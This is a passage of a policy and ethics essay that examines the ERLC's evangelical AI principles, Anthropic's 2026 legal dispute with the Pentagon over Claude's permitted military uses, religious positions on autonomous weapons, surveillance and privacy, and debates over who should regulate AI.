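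Albert points out that the directive never defines "appropriate". Albert also cites reports that under a revised targeting doctrine, AI would initiate actions and people would monitor them, whereas under earlier doctrine people initiated them. The directive sets stricter requirements than Article 10 for what must happen before a weapon enters service, but neither text clearly requires a person to approve each attack.

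### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 these questions led to a dispute between the Defense Department and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic did not object to the military's existing use of Claude within Maven, but it refused to allow Claude to be used for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 24 February he gave the company three days to accept such terms. It declined, and on 3 March Hegseth formally found that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk". The department then ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

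The government's case is partly about who limits the military's use of a model. Under an "any lawful use" contract, only the law does. The case is also about reliability. Hegseth argued that a model with too many restrictions might shut down during an operation and cause it to fail. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the government. Judge Gregory Katsas called the prospect of such a failure "deeply sobering", as quoted in Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority also rejected Anthropic's claims that the government had violated its rights to free speech and due process.

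Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not count "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, had struck down a parallel designation under a different law. She found that the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticizing it. Her ruling was still in effect when the appeals court decided its case.

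On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

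The judges had to decide whether the Pentagon may exclude a supplier, not whether autonomous weapons are wrong. The government's concern about reliability is serious, since soldiers may die if a system they depend on stops working. But if a company states its limits before signing a contract, a commander can plan around them or buy from someone else.

Article 10 could support either side, depending on who counts as "human agents". If the term includes the engineers who build a system, they have good reason to refuse uses for which they would share the blame. If only the soldiers and officials who use the system are responsible, a supplier has a weaker claim to restrict how they use it.

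### Stricter religious positions

Andrew Walker, who signed the 2019 statement, sided with Anthropic on autonomous weapons. In a March 2026 article for National Review, he urges AI companies to insist on human control of lethal decisions and says that AI must never have "full autonomy over the decision to kill". Most of his reasons do not depend on a responsibility gap. He argues from Genesis that a human being must carry out any justified killing, because the victim bears God's image. He also argues that feeling the weight of taking a life restrains a soldier, and that a machine cannot feel it. Walker believes that the US military's stated policy already requires the human authorisation he insists on, but its directive is looser than that.

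Fourteen Catholic scholars went further in a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court. They argue that autonomous weapons fail the conditions of just war "by definition" (Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists, 2026). Someone must judge whether each use of force is proportionate and spares noncombatants, which they say takes practical wisdom that no pattern-matching system has. Anthropic objects to autonomous weapons because current AI is too unreliable, but the scholars would reject even perfectly reliable ones. They also oppose mass surveillance as a violation of privacy and human dignity.

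Their argument uses the same just war principles as Article 10 but leads to a ban that the signers did not include. It is convincing for a drone searching a town, where the commander cannot know in advance who will be near the target. It is less convincing for a weapon that a commander releases for ten minutes against warships in an empty stretch of sea, after judging that any attack there would be proportionate.

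Pope Leo XIV teaches in *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (authoritative letter) released on 25 May 2026, that nobody may leave "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to AI, as quoted in the USCCB's *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI* (2026). He is also more specific than the signers about blame, and wants responsibility defined "at every stage", from the designers of a system to the people who rely on it, according to Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026).

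Leo also rejects just war theory, the standard the signers rely on. Albert quotes him as calling it "now outdated" because governments have so often used it to justify any kind of war, although Leo preserves a right to self-defense "in the strictest sense". This is awkward for the Catholic scholars, who two months earlier had based their main argument against autonomous weapons on just war conditions. Albert, also a Catholic, respectfully disagrees with the pope, arguing that some aggressors will fight no matter what diplomats offer them.

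In April 2026, twenty religious leaders wrote to the senior members of the armed services committees in Congress. They said the decision to take a life "must never be delegated to a machine", as Axios reported. Like Walker and the pope, they forbid a delegation that Article 10 describes as impossible. They also complained that the Pentagon's guidance on human judgment is "ill-defined" and that the defense secretary can change it at any time without asking Congress.

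## What may governments do with AI, and who should make the rules?

The religious leaders who wrote to Congress in 2026 did not want the defense secretary alone to set the rules for AI weapons. The ERLC's signers had made a broader point in Article 11, that society should not leave decisions about AI to the companies that develop it or to governments. In Article 9 they accept AI in policing, intelligence and surveillance, but condemn its use to suppress free expression and other basic rights. They do not explicitly call for regulation, and they mention religious liberty only in the ERLC's name.

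### What government is for

The signers cite the same two Bible passages under both articles. In Romans 13:1-7, Paul tells Christians in Rome to obey the authorities because God has appointed them to punish wrongdoers. 1 Peter 2:13-14 gives similar advice, on the grounds that governors exist to punish people who do evil and praise those who do good. In Article 11, the signers take most of their account of government from these verses but add a purpose found in neither passage, to "uphold civil liberties".

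The signers needed to add a limit on government authority, because both passages mainly explain why people should obey, and a police state could use them to justify itself. The signers believe that human rights come from God, so a government whose authority comes from God cannot use it to take those rights away. Thacker made the same point in a Christianity Today essay the week of the launch, writing that even rulers "are accountable to God for how they rule".

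The limits in Article 9 depend partly on intention, since the signers reject security uses of AI that "seek to dehumanize, depersonalize, or harm" people. A police force that jails the wrong man because of a careless computer match has harmed him without seeking to. The word "harm" is also too broad. Prison harms people, and the signers want governments to punish evil, so they presumably meant unjust harm.

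### Surveillance without violating privacy

Article 8 is hard to reconcile with Article 9. In Article 8, the signers say that governments should not violate privacy "even in the pursuit of the common good", and they require informed consent for collecting personal data. But police and spies usually watch people who have not consented, and usually justify this by appeal to the common good.

The best way to reconcile the two articles is to say that some surveillance limits privacy without violating it. American police can search a home if they show a judge evidence of a crime and get a warrant, and most people don't think this violates the suspect's rights. Romans 13 fits this view, because it gives rulers authority to punish people who do wrong. On this view, police could watch a suspect, but not a whole city in the hope of learning something useful. But the signers never say this. They approve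 of "surveillance" without mentioning warrants, courts or grounds for suspicion.

In Article 5, which is mostly about bias, the signers also reject using AI to further any ideology that seeks to "subjugate human autonomy under the power of the state". Defending "autonomy" is slightly surprising for evangelicals, and Thacker's essay describes sin as a desire for "autonomy and power outside the design of God". The signers probably meant that people must be free to answer to God, and that a state that controls their beliefs takes away that freedom.

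### A camera outside a mosque

Suppose a man has threatened to attack a mosque, and the police have his photograph. They put a camera across the street. As five hundred people arrive for Friday prayers, software compares every passing face with the photograph and alerts an officer if it finds a match.

The police have a legitimate purpose under Article 9 because they are trying to protect lives. Article 8 is harder to satisfy, because the software scans 500 people who never agreed to it. The police can argue that the scan barely affects anyone's privacy if the software deletes each face within a second, but if they keep the images, they have a record of who worships at the mosque. A strict reader would object even to the one-second scan, because the signers allow no exceptions to consent.

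Article 5 requires human oversight to correct for bias and error. If the software wrongly matches one face in every 500, it will flag about one innocent worshipper each Friday, or about 52 a year. If the wanted man comes once and the software recognises him, 52 of the year's 53 alerts will still be wrong. An officer therefore has to compare the face with the photograph before stopping anyone. Under Article 11, the officer must also be the one who decides whether to stop someone, and the public, including the worshippers, should have a say in whether the camera is there.

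Now suppose that an intelligence unit asks for the images so that it can question people with unwelcome religious views. The signers would clearly condemn this, though the camera and the software are the same. In a harder, intermediate case, the police keep the images because they might help solve a future crime, with no wish to trouble anyone. An immigrant then stops going to prayers because he fears the images will count against him in a visa interview. Nobody sought to harm him, so the ban in Article 9 does not clearly apply. Article 8 protects him better, because its rule against violating privacy does not depend on anyone's motives, but it is also the article that is hardest to reconcile with the signers' approval of surveillance.

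The Southern Baptist confession of faith offers a clearer principle. *2025 Public Policy Agenda* (Leatherwood and Daniel, 2025), the ERLC's list of its aims in Washington, quotes the confession's teaching that the state owes every church "protection and full freedom". The camera may provide protection but reduce freedom. The confession also forbids the state to favour one religious group over others, so any rule the police adopt for the mosque should be one that a Baptist church would accept for itself.

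### How religious liberty enters

Thacker's essay describes how China uses AI to control religion. In August 2018, human rights groups told a United Nations committee that China was holding more than a million Uyghur Muslims. Human Rights Watch reported that officials made Uyghurs swear loyalty to the president and renounce their faith. Thacker adds that the authorities took DNA samples from Uyghurs and used AI to track their movements, and that Chinese Christians increasingly lived under similar surveillance.

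He argues that authoritarian governments target believers "precisely because they answer to a higher authority". He thinks religious freedom weakens such governments because it lets people disagree in public. He says everyone should have this freedom, whether or not they ever become Christians, and he extends it beyond belief to the "freedom to be seen as more than just data". On this view, facial recognition can violate religious liberty even if the state never closes a mosque.

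Thacker also discusses the historian Yuval Noah Harari's argument that AI favours tyranny. According to Harari, democracy grew from recognising that no one person or group should hold all knowledge, and AI could gather that knowledge in one place again. Thacker replies that this will not happen "unless we allow it", which is more a hope than an argument. He asks Christians to speak up for persecuted people and help improve the technology, but proposes no law.

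Thacker's essay explains what the signers probably had in mind when they condemned the suppression of "other basic human rights", but signing the statement did not mean endorsing the essay. The ERLC has since supported the Uyghurs more practically by urging Congress to give them priority as refugees, as Leatherwood and Daniel report.

### From principles to regulation

The ERLC began by asking to be consulted. In November 2021, its acting president, Brent Leatherwood, urged President Biden to include faith leaders, among them an evangelical, on government bodies dealing with AI (Quintanilla, 2021, *ERLC Urges President Biden to Allow Faith Leaders to Offer Input*). Some coverage, such as ChurchLeaders' *ERLC Issues Urgent Call to Biden Regarding Religious Liberty and Artificial Intelligence*, treated this as a question of religious liberty.

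The word "regulate" first appeared in June 2023, when the Southern Baptist Convention's messengers adopted the resolution *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies*. They called on "civic, industry, and government leaders" to develop, maintain, regulate and use AI with great care, and said that human dignity must be central to any regulations. They did not mention religious liberty, surveillance or war. The ERLC said the resolution would be the "cornerstone" of its work on AI.

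Leatherwood then wrote to members of the House of Representatives, asking them to develop AI policy before problems arose. He enclosed a book and recommended the 12 principles of 2019, but did not ask for any particular law. He also slightly misread the resolution, telling them that it called on policy makers to "proactively engage and shape" new technologies. That sentence in the resolution begins with "We", meaning the messengers. The ERLC's 2025 agenda has the same mistake.

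The commission's later documents are no more specific. The ERLC policy brief *Support Efforts to Shape Artificial Intelligence and Technology that Emphasize Human Dignity* puts dignity "at the center of any AI regulation" but doesn't name a bill. AI is the last item in the 2025 agenda, where Leatherwood and Daniel ask for policies "ranging from work to warfare". On payday loans, by contrast, they point to a bill that would cap interest at 36%. The 2026 agenda has an AI item with the same title as the brief, according to Arkansas Baptist's *ERLC issues 2026 public policy agenda*.

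AI may simply not be a priority for the people the ERLC serves. More than 1,000 of them answered a survey in early 2025, and their five main concerns were abortion, marriage, gender, religious liberty and human trafficking, according to ERLC's *2025 Annual Report* (2025). The technology measures that the commission has supported by name reflect these concerns:

| Measure | What it does | What the ERLC did | Specific to AI? |
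|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act | Makes deepfake pornography a crime and gives websites 48 hours to remove it | Welcomed its passage in 2025 | In part |
| SCREEN Act | Would make pornography sites check users' ages | Supports it | No |
| Texas age-verification law | Requires age checks on sites where at least a third of the content is harmful to minors | Filed a brief defending it in the Supreme Court, which upheld it 6–3 | No |
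| Eyes on the Board Act | Would require schools to block social media to receive certain federal funds | Supports it | No |

The ERLC has good reasons for wanting to keep children away from pornography, and it makes a similar case for limiting social media in schools. But none of these measures restricts what a government may do with AI, the subject of Article 9. Age checks also raise the problem in Article 8, since adults may have to prove who they are to a website to protect other people's children. A supporter could reasonably answer that a site can confirm someone's age without keeping their name, though this assumes that people can give up a little privacy for the common good.

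Southern Baptists' most recent texts on AI are mainly about church life. The ERLC's 2025 guide for churches covers problems such as a pastor who preaches sermons drafted by AI and students who have never written a paper without it. In April 2026, pastors, professors and representatives of every SBC entity met to work on the *Brentwood Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Christian Ministry* (2026) from Lifeway, the denomination's publisher. Thacker was the principal drafter. The statement builds on the 2019 and 2023 texts but deals with preaching, counselling and the handling of church members' data, and does not address government policy.

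In November 2026, Alabama Baptists adopted a resolution that warns against deception, job losses and reliance on chatbots. The Alabama Baptist's *Pastoral support, AI concerns among 4 resolutions* (2026) summarises it as also "urging oversight", but does not specify whether governments, companies or churches should provide it.

### Should Congress override the states?

The main American dispute over who regulates AI is about whether federal law should preempt, or override, state law. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in a large budget bill. The National Association of Evangelicals joined other faith leaders in opposing it, arguing that both levels of government have a role in protecting people from harm. It also objected that states would have to give up their own rules to receive broadband funding.

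Many Republicans opposed the ban too. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium* quotes seventeen Republican governors complaining that Congress was stripping states of their rights without a proper debate. Forty state attorneys general called it "irresponsible" to stop the states while Congress failed to act, according to The Washington Stand, a conservative Christian news site. Senator Blackburn introduced an amendment to strike the ban and celebrated its removal in *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win for Children*.

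There is also a serious case against leaving AI rules to the states. According to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*, President Trump argued in a December 2025 executive order that a patchwork of state laws could make compliance costly, interfere with interstate trade and slow innovation. A developer usually sells the same model everywhere, so it may follow the strictest state's rules nationwide. That state's legislators would then be governing millions of people who cannot vote for them, which is hard to reconcile with the public role that the signers want. The Christian Post's *Nonpartisan group calls for moratorium on AI regulation in Virginia* reports that the Virginia Institute for Public Policy, which usually favours state-level decisions, supported the ten-year pause so that Congress could take the lead.

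This argument is much stronger if Congress replaces the state rules with adequate ones of its own. A bipartisan House proposal would override state laws for only three years and includes federal measures on AI governance (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). States have increasingly passed their own rules despite Trump's warnings (ABC News, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, 2026). The privacy group EPIC, which has fought every federal attempt at preemption since December 2025, says neither a president nor an agency can cancel those rules (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

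The ERLC does not appear to have taken a side on preemption, which it does not mention in its policy brief or in the AI passages of its 2025 agenda and annual report. It did publish a guide for pastors to Trump's AI Action Plan, which aims to limit regulation at the federal and state levels, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump's AI Action Plan* (2025), but publishing a guide to the plan does not amount to endorsing it. The commission defended a state's power to protect children in the Texas case and supports a federal law for the same purpose, so its record gives little basis for guessing its position. The 2023 resolution does not clarify it either, because the messengers asked "government leaders" to regulate without specifying which ones.

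### If neither developers nor governments, then who?

The signers want the public to help shape AI policy, and they object to leaving the decisions to developers or "to governments to set norms". They probably meant that neither group should decide alone. If governments set no rules, nobody could enforce any, and the signers could hardly expect governments to protect people from harm.

In a democracy, the public makes rules mostly by electing a government, so a law that Congress passes after open debate might satisfy Article 11. A policy that police keep secret would not satisfy it, and neither would a company's terms of service. The signers describe no procedure for involving the public, such as hearings, citizens' panels or votes, and they do not explain what should happen when the public disagrees. Leatherwood's request for seats on government bodies would bring in more voices, but an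 evangelical representative speaks for evangelicals, not for the public. In the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, the developer and the government department each wanted to set the limits on military use. Article 11 is a reason to leave that decision to neither, but it does not settle who should make it.

### When does relying on AI become handing over authority?

The signers also write that AI "should never be delegated the governing authority" that God has given to human beings alone. The word "should" makes this a prohibition, unlike the denial in Article 10. A city that let software make the final decision about who goes to jail would clearly violate this prohibition. But in Article 3 the signers welcome AI that informs human decisions, and most officials who use AI would say they only take its advice.

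The officer outside the mosque shows how advice from software can turn into authority. If the officer compares the flagged man with the photograph and lets him go, the flag was only advice. If the department orders officers to detain everyone the software flags, the software determines who is detained, even though a human carries out the arrest. The result is much the same if officers are free to refuse but have no time to check.

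So an official with the legal power to overrule a machine can still leave nearly all of the judgment to it, and the signers offer no test for whether this has happened. One test is whether the official can give the person affected a reason for the decision other than the software's output. This is better than counting how often officials overrule the system, because a very accurate system would seldom need correcting. A tax office could still use AI to choose which returns to examine, as long as an inspector then found the evidence of fraud before imposing a penalty.

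Article 11's prohibition on delegating governing authority to AI might even apply to war. Aquinas based the ruler's right to wage war on Romans 13:4, part of the passage the signers cite under Article 11. If choosing whom to kill is an exercise of governing authority, Article 11 forbids leaving that choice to AI, even though Article 10 does not clearly do so. A defender of autonomous weapons could reply that the authority belongs to the ruler who orders the war, and that a drone, like a soldier, only carries out the order. But when a soldier chooses a target, a human still makes the choice.
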